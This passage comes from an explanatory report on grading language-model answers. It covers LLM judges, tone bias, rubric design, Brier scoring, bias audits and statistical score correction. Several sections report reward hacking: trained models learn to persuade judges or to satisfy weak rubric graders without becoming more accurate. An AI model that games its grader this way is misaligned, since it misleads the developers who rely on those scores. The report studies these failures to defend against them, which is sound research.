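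### The evaluators compared

The table combines these comparisons with the evidence from earlier sections. "Little evidence" marks cells that rest on a single small study, indirect evidence or none.

| Evaluator | Taste | Factual questions | Expert work | Long answers | Training at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Best choice when the raters resemble the users | Unreliable without a reference, good with one | Likely to miss errors (little evidence) | Missed most factual errors in confident answers (little evidence) | Too slow to score every answer, but can supply training comparisons |
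| Experts | Useful for specialist work, but may not share users' taste (little evidence) | Accurate but expensive | Best available, though they often disagree | Best available, though they often disagree | Too expensive except for checks |
| Reward model | Predicts the taste of people like its raters | Varies greatly between models | Little evidence | Weak on finance questions (little evidence) | Fast and cheap, but training exploits its biases |
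| LLM judge | Agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another | Good mainly when it knows the answer | Somewhat below experts' agreement (one large study) | Mixed results | Practical, but a model can learn to persuade it (little evidence) |
| LLM judge with reference answer | A reference adds little when many answers are good (little evidence) | Best combination of accuracy and cost | Good when there is one right answer (little evidence) | Good on accuracy, weaker on support for claims | Promising where correct references exist (little evidence) |

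Human ratings usually cost too much to use as training rewards, the task in the last column. An LLM judge without a reference answer is affordable, but Chenyu Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that its verdicts do not reliably track correctness, so a model trained against it can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues found much the same with human evaluators.

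### Dividing the work

The strengths in the table suggest giving the LLM judge most of the grading and saving experts for work it can't do reliably. Experts should first write or check the reference answers, because one correct reference can be used to grade every model's answer to that question. The judge then grades all the answers, comparing each pair in both orders.

Experts should review disputed items. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which discusses financial uses, recommends expert review when judges strongly disagree and warns against averaging away the disagreement. A verdict may also be unreliable if it changes when the order of the answers is reversed.

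Whether a model gives the same verdict when the order of two passages is swapped can be a useful sign of accuracy. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small models which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, and compared the verdicts with trained assessors' labels. The models contradicted themselves on 24–45% of pairs when the order changed. On the other pairs, they agreed with the assessors 85–93% of the time.

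The models' confidence was much less useful. It was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts, and in about three-quarters of the contradictory pairs it exceeded 0.95 in both orders. The typed decision models' probabilities were more informative in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. For most cues, 30% of verdicts with probabilities below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone, or a citation in the better answer, could overturn even confident verdicts, so developers worried about tone should not rely on probabilities alone.

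Experts also need to check a random sample of the undisputed items, because even a unanimous panel of judges can be wrong, as Kohli found.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers, the judge contradicts itself on 1,200, and an expert needs five minutes to review each pair. Reviewing every pair would take about 830 hours. Reviewing those 1,200 and a random 300 of the others would take 125 hours. If the experts found that the judge was wrong on 15 of the 300, its estimated error rate on pairs where it didn't contradict itself would be 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. The developer can also use this kind of sample to correct the judge's overall score.

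At GDPval's pace of over an hour per comparison, the same plan would take more than 1,500 hours. For work that complex, the developer may have to review only some of the disputed items, chosen at random or by how much harm an error would cause.

Experts should record their own verdicts before seeing the judge's, because some experts in Zheng and colleagues' study were willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's reasoning. If the judge's explanation is persuasive but wrong, showing it first could keep experts from noticing the errors they are checking the sample for.

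## How should criteria be written so that tone does not pass for accuracy?

Experts, crowdworkers and LLM judges all work from written instructions, and when those instructions are vague, tone can decide the verdict. Suppose a developer tells raters to "choose the more helpful, knowledgeable answer". A rater who doesn't know the capital of Vanuatu has to guess which answer comes from someone who does, and "I'm sure it's Luganville" sounds more knowledgeable than "I'm not certain, but maybe Port Vila". The capital is Port Vila, but a rater who chooses Luganville has still followed the instruction fairly well.

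The word "helpful" also leaves raters to decide how much accuracy counts, so two careful raters can follow the instruction and still disagree.

### Rewriting the instruction

A better instruction has raters determine what is true before they record their preferences. Rewriting the instruction this way takes six changes. Some evidence supports a few of them, and the others are based on common practice or plain reasoning.

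Raters should start by listing the answer's factual claims, one per line. For "I'm sure it's Port Vila", they should list only "it's Port Vila", because "I'm sure" isn't about Vanuatu. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled whole sentences and could call a sentence accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. Annotators for *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) instead received a ready-made list of single claims. Neither example tests whether a list reduces tone bias.

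Indirect evidence supports limiting each criterion to a single claim. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which an LLM grader marked a criterion as met but three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, even though the grader's instructions required every part.

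The second change is to have raters check every claim against a source and name that source. Hosking and colleagues told their error-checkers to use Wikipedia or Google to look for factual errors, but they still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. That instruction leaves raters to decide which claims to look up, and they may not think a confident claim needs checking. Requiring a source for every claim removes that choice, though none of these studies tested such a rule.

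The evidence for giving evaluators a reference sheet is stronger, since reference answers helped every judge that Krumdick and colleagues tested. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), raters saw trusted correct answers and known incorrect ones, so they could recognise misconceptions without doing their own research. A sheet that lists Luganville as a common mistake would make the confident wrong answer easy to catch. Raters in that study also worked through four examples and answered four simple check questions, and the researchers discarded the data from anyone who failed the checks.

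Raters should also record accuracy before they give any overall score. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from two groups, one that checked the answers for a list of errors and one that never saw the list. For almost every type of error, the error-checkers' overall scores correlated more strongly with the errors. But the error-checkers had reported those errors themselves, and someone who has just marked a mistake will naturally lower the score. Checking first therefore ties the overall score to the errors that raters notice, but doesn't help with the errors they miss.

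The fourth change is to let raters answer "cannot verify", because some facts are hard to settle. Chance-corrected agreement among Hosking and colleagues' raters was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. A rater who must choose between "correct" and "incorrect" will sometimes have to guess, and tone is the easiest thing to guess from. Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* could choose "Can't Confidently Assess", but the researchers asked them to try to avoid it. That request makes sense, since a hurried rater could use the option for every difficult claim. Asking raters to write down where they looked should discourage this. These studies did not compare forms with and without the option, so its benefit is still an assumption.

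A citation should count only if the source exists and supports the claim. Voters on Search Arena seemed to value irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so raters need this rule, though that result doesn't show whether they would follow it. Support and truth also need separate labels, as in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, because a genuine source can be wrong and a true claim can come with an invented source.

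The last change is to score style separately. Raters who like an answer but have nowhere to say so may rate its accuracy higher. Telling them to keep the two apart does not reliably work. Hosking and colleagues asked raters to judge each criterion separately, explaining that a correct but irrelevant answer, for example, should still pass on factuality. The raters still reported more factual errors in irrelevant answers. It is safer to have different people rate accuracy and style. Hosking and colleagues did this for assertiveness, but they did not test whether it improved the accuracy ratings.

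### Does it help to warn the evaluator?

A developer could also keep the old task and add a warning about tone. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three LLM judges and seven kinds of bias. Its two most relevant tests are built from questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark about common misconceptions.

Each test had 500 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. For the citation test, a language model added invented studies and academic jargon to the wrong answers. For the confidence test, it rewrote the wrong answers with phrases such as "It is an indisputable fact that". It also rewrote the right answers to sound less impressive. The researchers read 50 rewritten examples from each test and found that the facts had not changed.

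The judges had to pick the correct answer and could not declare a tie. The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with two remedies:

- The warning described the bias before the judge chose. For citations, it said that fake references do not make an answer more correct, and that an answer without references may still be right.
- In self-critique, the judge made its choice, looked for signs of the bias in that choice and then decided again.

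The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

| Judge | Citations, ordinary prompt | Citations, warning | Citations, self-critique | Assertive wording, ordinary prompt | Assertive wording, warning | Assertive wording, self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
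| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemma 4 did about as well as chance on the citation test. The warning raised its accuracy by almost 24 percentage points and the other two judges' by about 12. For assertive wording, the judges already chose correctly in 92–99% of pairs, so there was much less room for improvement.

The ordinary prompt had already told the judges to focus on factual correctness and avoid any bias, so the gains came from describing the particular bias. Self-critique also worked better on citations when the prompt was specific. It raised Claude's accuracy to 84.4% whether the prompt named the bias or listed all seven kinds, but only to 80.8% when the prompt mentioned "any systematic bias". A developer who lists all seven may therefore not need to know in advance which one to expect.

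Claude's errors show why self-critique helped less with citations. Claude made 106 mistakes with the ordinary prompt. Self-critique corrected 28 of them, and the warning corrected 62. One question asked what link a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield in *The Lancet* had confirmed. The right answer hesitantly said that there was no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the wrong one said that Wakefield had documented a link. In its self-critique, the judge wrote that the paper was fraudulent, but still called its choice of the wrong answer unbiased because that answer addressed the question more directly. The example also shows why support and truth need separate labels, since the paper was real and did claim a link, but the claim was false.

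Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 results across all seven biases, but it required extra calls to the judge. The paper calls the gains from warnings consistent, but its figures include seven small declines, including one for each judge on a test of fancy formatting. Yin and colleagues also tried an outside critic, a model trained to detect four of the seven biases. The critic lowered accuracy in five of nine cases on the three biases it had not seen in training.

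Both tests share a weakness with JudgeBiasBench that may make the warnings look more effective than they are. In the citation test, only the wrong answers had citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%. In the confidence test, a judge could do just as well by always rejecting the more assertive answer. The citation warning also told judges to ignore whether an answer had references, which is reasonable when sources are invented but discards the evidence that genuine sources provide.

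The citation test also mixed two cues, because the rewriting made some right answers casual or hesitant. The confidence test may have been easier than intended, because in the paper's example, the answer meant to be hedged states plainly that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports mixed results from a one-line warning, perhaps because the warning said only that the markers "may be deceiving". A judge could take that as a reason to distrust hedged answers. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly told judges not to penalise doubt. The studies also used different judges. A warning is easy to include, but it should not replace checking the claims.

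### How to score a hedge

Even if evaluators are biased against hedging, criteria should not simply reward it, because a model trained on a simple bonus for caution would learn to say "I'm not certain" about everything. *TruthfulQA*, for example, defines a truthful answer as one that avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. The benchmark therefore also measures how informative answers are.

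A better target is calibration. The Brier score measures it by comparing the probability that an answer expresses with what turns out to be true:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose "sure" means 0.95 and "maybe" means 0.6. A "sure" answer then scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is wrong. A "maybe" answer scores 0.16 if it is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. Hedging therefore worsens the score by about 0.16 when the answer is right and improves it by about 0.54 when the answer is wrong.

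On average, "sure" scores better than "maybe" only if the answer has more than a 77.5% chance of being right, which is halfway between 0.6 and 0.95. In Zhou and colleagues' exam-question tests, 53% of the confidently worded answers were right. Under this rule, those answers would have averaged 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have averaged if worded as "maybe".

Criteria should count a claim stated without a hedge as "sure", since readers treat it that way. Otherwise a model could avoid the larger penalty for confident errors by deleting "I'm sure" and leaving the claim unchanged.

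The developer also has to decide how to score a reply that gives no answer. Leaving these replies out of the score would let a model improve its result by declining every difficult question. One option is to give them 0.25, the score that a 50% forecast always earns. A model would then do best by declining below a 55% chance of being right, saying "maybe" between 55% and 77.5%, and sounding sure above that. A medical service might prefer a value that makes declining more attractive.

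Assigning a probability to a phrase requires judgement. In the reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on answers beginning "I think it's" only 44% of the time. A developer might therefore set that phrase at 0.4, although reliance is not a probability. A right answer would then receive a penalty of 0.36 and a wrong one 0.16, so the model would do better by naming the wrong city. Any value below 0.5 has this effect because it treats "I think it's Port Vila" as a forecast that the capital is probably somewhere else.

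Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how people in a particular setting respond to each phrase, and requiring more certainty where mistakes are dangerous. Phrases that people interpret very differently may be better left out of the scoring.

Cautious wording also doesn't always admit doubt. In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), annotators judged how responses treated claims the researchers had invented, using five labels that ranged from "says it does not exist" to "treats it as real, without caution". A response that attributed the invented claim to an unnamed source counted as treating it as real with caution, not as saying that it couldn't verify the claim. By the same rule, "Some sources say it's Luganville" still presents Luganville as the capital.

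### The finished criteria

The following text for human raters combines these changes. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

> You will see a question, an answer and a reference sheet of trusted correct answers and common mistakes.
>
> 1. List each factual claim in the answer on its own line. Leave out phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think".
> 2. Check every claim, including those that sound obviously true. Use the reference sheet first. If it doesn't cover the claim, find a reliable source and record it.
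> 3. Mark each claim "correct", "incorrect" or "cannot verify". For "cannot verify", write down where you looked.
> 4. Open every source the answer cites. Record whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. Give no credit to a citation that fails either check. Do not mark a claim incorrect just because it has no citation.
> 5. Mark the main answer to the question "correct", "incorrect", "cannot verify" or "no answer". Do not change this mark later.
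> 6. Record how certain the main answer sounds: "sure", "unsure" or "no answer". Count a plain statement as "sure".
> 7. Only now, rate the clarity of the writing from 1 to 5. Ignore whether the claims are true and how certain they sound.

If the developer can afford it, a different person should do the last step. Raters should also be paid for the time this longer form takes, because they may guess if they have to hurry. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a selected group of trained raters who have a reason to be careful.

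Criteria for an LLM judge need more explicit wording, because the judge may not be able to open a source and a program has to read its reply.

> You will receive a question, a reference answer and one answer to grade. Judge whether the answer's claims are true. List each factual claim separately, quote the words in the reference that confirm or contradict it, and label it "correct", "incorrect" or "cannot verify". Judge only what the answer states, without filling in missing facts from context. Do not change a label because of words such as "maybe" or "definitely", since sounding sure or unsure does not make an answer correct or incorrect. If a phrase changes the claim itself, as in "it seems unlikely to be Port Vila", judge the changed claim. Treat a citation as evidence only if you have opened the source and it supports the claim. If you cannot open it, label the citation "not checked"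 and give it neither credit nor a penalty. Finish with two lines. On the first, label the main answer "correct", "incorrect", "cannot verify" or "no answer". On the second, label its tone "sure", "unsure" or "no answer", and count a plain statement as "sure". Do not give an overall score.

The instruction about missing facts addresses another common mistake, in which the grader gives credit for something the answer only implied or left out. This happened in 35% of the wrongly accepted criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. The sentence about changed claims is there because some phrases that researchers count as hedges, such as "seems unlikely", can reverse an answer's meaning.

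To compare two answers, the developer should have the judge label each one in a separate call and let a program compare the labels. If both main answers are labeled correct, the program records a tie on accuracy. A judge that compares the answers directly may use tone to break ties, as GPT-4o-mini did even when it could declare a tie. The developer can use a separate prompt to assess style.

### The four Vanuatu answers again

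The table applies both versions to the four answers. The column for the old instruction assumes an evaluator who doesn't know the capital and judges by tone, while the other columns assume one who has the reference answer.

| Answer | Old instruction | Accuracy | Tone | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure it's Port Vila" | Joint first | Correct | Sure | 0.0025 |
| "I'm not certain, but maybe Port Vila" | Joint last | Correct | Unsure | 0.16 |
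| "I'm not certain, but maybe Luganville" | Joint last | Incorrect | Unsure | 0.36 |
| "I'm sure it's Luganville" | Joint first | Incorrect | Sure | 0.9025 |

Under the old instruction, the worst answer ties with the best. The new criteria give both Port Vila answers the same accuracy label, so wording gives neither an advantage on accuracy. The Brier score then separates them and ranks the confident wrong answer last, because that answer is the most likely to mislead someone.

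An evaluator who knows the capital would probably do better with the old instruction than the table suggests, but that instruction doesn't put accuracy first. The new criteria can't supply missing knowledge either. Without the reference answer, a rater who couldn't find the capital should mark all four answers "cannot verify". That result isn't very useful, but it keeps the confident wrong answer, "I'm sure it's Luganville", from winning.

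The Brier score should not replace the accuracy label. A single answer's score depends partly on luck. Also, a model that is right 60% of the time and always says "maybe", meaning 60% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but still wrong on 40% of questions.

### Itemised rubrics for longer answers

An answer to a medical question may contain dozens of claims and can also go wrong by leaving something out. Many developers therefore write an itemised rubric, which is a checklist for one question. HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote the checklists, which cover qualities such as factuality, safety and communication. An LLM grader typically marks each item as met or not met, and a program adds up the points.

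Researchers check such a grader by comparing its marks with physicians' marks on the same items. Raw agreement can mislead here. If an answer meets 20 of 100 criteria, a grader that marks every item "not met" will be right 80% of the time without reading anything. A common alternative is macro-F1, which scores "met" and "not met" separately and averages the two:

F1 = 2 × correct uses of a label / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

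In the example, F1 is 0.89 for "not met" and 0 for "met", so the lazy grader's macro-F1 is only 0.44.

Like HealthBench, *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses agreement between physicians as the standard for its automated grader. Two physicians and the grader rated the same 50 cases. Using the same measure, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with human graders in medicine and science, which is within the range that HealthBench and a similar benchmark report for agreement between people. This suggests that leading models can apply a checklist about as consistently as people do, though it doesn't show that the checklist contains the right items.

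The standard for an acceptable grader can also be too easy to meet. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared its grader with the majority vote of three senior physicians on 159 items. The grader could pass in either of two ways, one of which required only that the 95% confidence interval around its macro-F1 include the physicians' average. A smaller sample gives a wider interval, so that test is easier to pass with less evidence.

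### Models that learn the checklist

A rubric that works for grading may fail once a model trains on it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rubric scores as its reward. One version used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which is cheap but often marks unmet criteria as met. The other used gpt-oss-120b, which is much more accurate.

At each stage, the researchers measured the share of newly satisfied criteria, according to the model's grader, that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model was increasingly learning to satisfy the grader instead of the criteria. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

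The better grader, gpt-oss-120b, did not solve the whole problem. The three leading models compared the original model's answers with those it gave after medical training with this grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

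Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether the answer is true or require it to leave something out. On HealthBench the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. A criterion such as "names Port Vila as the capital" checks one fact, but an answer can satisfy it and then add five false statements about the city without losing points.

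Points for disclaimers are particularly easy to earn, because a model can paste the same disclaimer into every answer. A criterion that rewards "acknowledging uncertainty" would probably reward these stock disclaimers too. A safer criterion would require the answer to identify what is uncertain, and would deduct points for expressing doubt about something the reference answer settles.

This explanation is plausible but rests on correlations, since the researchers did not retrain the model with different weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal, in which a judge that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model, but attributes it to how the scores are combined. Regrouping the criteria raised the answers' appropriateness by 10.8 points without making them less complete. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help, so length alone was not the cause. Missing penalties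 and a poor method of combining scores could both contribute.

Adding up points lets strength in one area hide a failure in another. Suppose a rubric for the Vanuatu question has ten equal criteria, nine about detail and presentation and one about the city. A polished answer that wrongly names Luganville could still score 90%. Developers can prevent this by failing any answer whose main claim is wrong, whatever else it contains. They should also include a criterion that deducts points for any false claim, because a list of required facts can't cover every possible error.

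*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training run in which an independent measure of quality rose, peaked and then fell while the rubric score kept improving. It proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria each time so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some parts of the rubric score fell while the total rose. They compare answers on each quality separately, which keeps the qualities with the most criteria from dominating.

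Xia and colleagues also fill gaps in a rubric by working out what an overall preference signal rewards. They report that this generally improved answers in chat, science and medicine. But if the preferences include a dislike of hedging, the completed rubric may include it too.

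## How can you test an evaluation for tone bias and correct its scores?

Carefully written criteria may still leave some tone bias. To measure it, a developer can give the evaluator answers known to be true or false and change only their wording. If the verdicts change with the wording, the developer can use statistical methods to adjust a ranking or correct an accuracy score, though each method can also go wrong.

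### A matched-pair audit

The following procedure works for human raters, reward models and LLM judges.

1. Collect several hundred questions like those in the real evaluation, each with a checked right answer and a plausible wrong one.
2. Write every answer as a plain statement, with a strengthener and with a weakener. Use weakeners that leave the claim intact, such as "I think", and avoid those that could deny it, such as "seems unlikely".
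3. Make more versions with citations. Give the right answers either a genuine source that supports them or an invented one. Give the wrong answers either a genuine source that doesn't support them or an invented one.
4. Ask fluent speakers whether each version sounds natural and makes the same claim as the plain one.
5. Have the evaluator judge the versions separately, in random order. If the real evaluation compares answers, also show each matched pair in both orders and allow ties. A human rater should see only one version of each answer when grading answers singly.
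6. Submit some answers twice without changing them, to measure how often verdicts change for no reason.
7. Count the changed verdicts in each direction, keeping right and wrong answers apart.

Every cue has to appear equally often in right and wrong answers. Citations didn't in Yin and colleagues' test, so a judge could score well just by rejecting every answer that had one.

The check by fluent speakers matters because unnatural Hindi templates probably caused much of the hedging penalty in Datta and Baitalik's pilot. They also used software to check the repaired test for duplicates, unusual lengths and wrong answers that accidentally contained the right one. The software flagged 101 of the 5,120 answers. They kept these in the test but also reported the results without them, and the conclusions were the same.

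A developer should repeat the audit after changing the judge or the type of question. Yang and colleagues tested judges on four datasets and found that no judge was best on all four. They also recommend reporting how many of the judge's replies the program could read, what it did with the rest and how it counted ties. Otherwise, a fault in the program could look like bias in the judge.

### Counting the flips

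Suppose a judge sees 500 right answers, each in a plain and a hedged version, with these invented results:

| | Hedged version accepted | Hedged version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain version accepted** | 455 | 20 |
| **Plain version rejected** | 5 | 20 |

The verdict flipped on 25 answers, so the flip rate is 5%. The judge accepted 95% of the plain versions and 92% of the hedged ones, a net penalty of three percentage points for hedging.

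The flip rate alone doesn't show bias. One of the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests changed 9.3% of its verdicts when asked again, so a 5% flip rate could be all noise. But random flips should go both ways about equally often, and here 20 went against the hedge and only five went in its favour. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.4% by McNemar's test, so the judge almost certainly penalises hedging.

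The wrong answers need a separate table. A judge that rejects hedged answers more often, whether they are right or wrong, will seem to improve on the wrong ones, and combining the two tables could hide the bias.

### How many pairs are enough?

If the true flip rate is 5%, a developer needs 59 pairs just to have a 95% chance of seeing one flip. Estimating the rate takes many more. For a flip rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the approximate number of pairs is

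n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With *p* at 0.05 and *m* at 0.02, this gives about 460 pairs. The table shows what a developer could conclude if exactly 5% of the verdicts flipped. It uses the exact form of McNemar's test and Wilson intervals, which are more reliable than the simple formula when percentages are small. Yang and colleagues used both methods to compare judges.

| Pairs | Flips | 95% interval for the flip rate | Flips in one direction needed to show bias (p < 0.05) |
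|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2–11.2% | Impossible with only five flips |
| 200 | 10 | 2.7–9.0% | 9 |
| 500 | 25 | 3.4–7.3% | 18 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4.1–6.0% | 61 |

About 500 pairs is therefore a sensible minimum. With 100 pairs, even five flips in the same direction could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

The 500 pairs should come from 500 different questions. If you apply five hedges to each of 100 questions instead, one faulty question can cause several flips.

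An audit that tests many cues will find some apparent biases by chance. A Holm correction prevents most of these false alarms by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Yang and colleagues applied it to 18 comparisons between successive judges, and only two differences remained significant.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

An audit measures bias on answers that the developer wrote for the purpose. A site such as Arena already has millions of votes on answers that differ in both style and content. Its operators estimate the effect of style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

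P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γz)))

Here *a* and *b* are the models' strengths, *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference affects the vote. A program estimates all the strengths and γ together. The gap between *a* and *b* then predicts how often A would win if both models wrote in the same style.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If A's answers are always one unit more assertive and γ is 0.25, the adjusted gap is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, and A should win only 54% of votes when the answers are equally assertive. The program can't estimate γ from these two models alone, because the difference in assertiveness is always the same, so its effect can't be separated from that of A's other qualities. Estimating γ requires votes in which the difference varies.

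LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced this method in August 2024 under the name "style control". Its regression, described in *Does style matter?* (2024), included length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so that 20 extra tokens counted for more between short answers than between long ones, and then normalised the result.

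Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two models were equally strong, the one with an advantage of one normalised unit in length would win about 56% of votes. The other three coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. They were two to four times as large when LMSYS left length out, probably because longer answers also tend to have more formatting.

The adjustment changed some models' ranks considerably, both overall and on a set of harder prompts.

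| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B had risen substantially, but its overall rank did not change.

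In April 2025, the operators added emojis and emotional tone to the regression. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model sorted the answers into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. These categories measure cheerfulness, so they don't separate a calm "It's Port Vila" from a calm "It may be Port Vila". To adjust for assertiveness, a developer would have to add a separate feature, such as the difference in the number of hedges between the two answers.

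The basic method is now easy to reuse because LMArena's free software package, *Arena-Rank*, contains the site's ranking code, including the part that controls for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also describes style control for the company's own leaderboard.

The same technique can adjust for things other than style. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias. But one adjustment doesn't suit every task. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style while it studied why style had different effects there.

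### When style is part of quality

Adjusting scores for style can remove credit for real merit. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a voter who prefers it for that reason is not making a mistake. The adjusted score estimates how two models would compare if they used the same style, but users get each model's actual style, so publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted scores makes sense.

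Style can also correlate with accuracy. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression would count some of that improvement as an effect of length.

Assertiveness raises the same problem when confident answers are right more often, as they were in Zhou and colleagues' exam-question tests (53%, against 32% for hedged ones). If the answers' errors were independent, voters who ignored tone, always chose a right answer over a wrong one and otherwise tossed a coin would prefer a confident answer to a hedged one about 60% of the time. In a regression that includes assertiveness but not accuracy, this preference would appear as an effect of tone, and correcting for it would penalise a model for justified confidence.

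A developer can reduce this problem by having experts check some of the answers and adding accuracy to the regression. The developer could also estimate γ from matched pairs, which have the same content, so only the wording can explain a preference. LMSYS called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

### Correcting an accuracy score

When an evaluator marks answers right or wrong, two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The observed accuracy combines the right answers that it accepts with the wrong answers that it fails to reject:

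observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A developer can correct an evaluator's scores with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from a 1978 paper. To use it, the developer has experts check a sample of the answers and compares their labels with the evaluator's verdicts.

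Suppose an LLM judge grades two models. Model A is assertive and right 70% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of its right answers, but its wrong answers sound convincing, so the judge rejects only 60% of them. Model B is cautious and right 75% of the time. The judge accepts only 80% of its right answers and rejects 95% of its wrong ones.

| | Model A (assertive) | Model B (cautious) |
|---|---|---|
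| True accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 78.5% | 61.3% |
| After one shared correction | 86.2% | 58.8% |
| After separate corrections | 70% | 75% |

The judge puts A, the worse model, 17 points ahead. For the shared correction, the developer pools equal numbers of both models' answers and finds a sensitivity of 0.872 and a specificity of 0.759. Correcting both models' scores with these figures widens A's lead to 27 points.

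Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity can't fix a wrong ranking. If the judge does better than chance, the model with the higher observed score also gets the higher corrected score. The formula also divides the gap between the scores by a number less than one, which widens it. Detecting whether the judge treats A and B differently requires separate sensitivity and specificity figures for each model.

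*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) defines "judge invariance" as the assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. Tone bias breaks this assumption whenever one model hedges more than another.

Even within a single dataset, the correction assumes that the labeller's accuracy rates in a checked sample hold for the whole set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs that GPT-5.4 had labelled as similar or not. In a checked sample of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper acknowledges the assumption that these rates hold for all the pairs.

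### How many answers experts need to check

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers from each model, and experts check a random 300 of each. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for each model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the experts' 300 labels alone | ±5.2 | ±4.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±6.8 | ±5.6 |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 | ±3.7 |

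The correction estimates the model's accuracy less precisely than the experts' sample alone would, because it uses that sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to measure accuracy directly.

PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes, starts from the experts' result and uses the judge to make a small adjustment:

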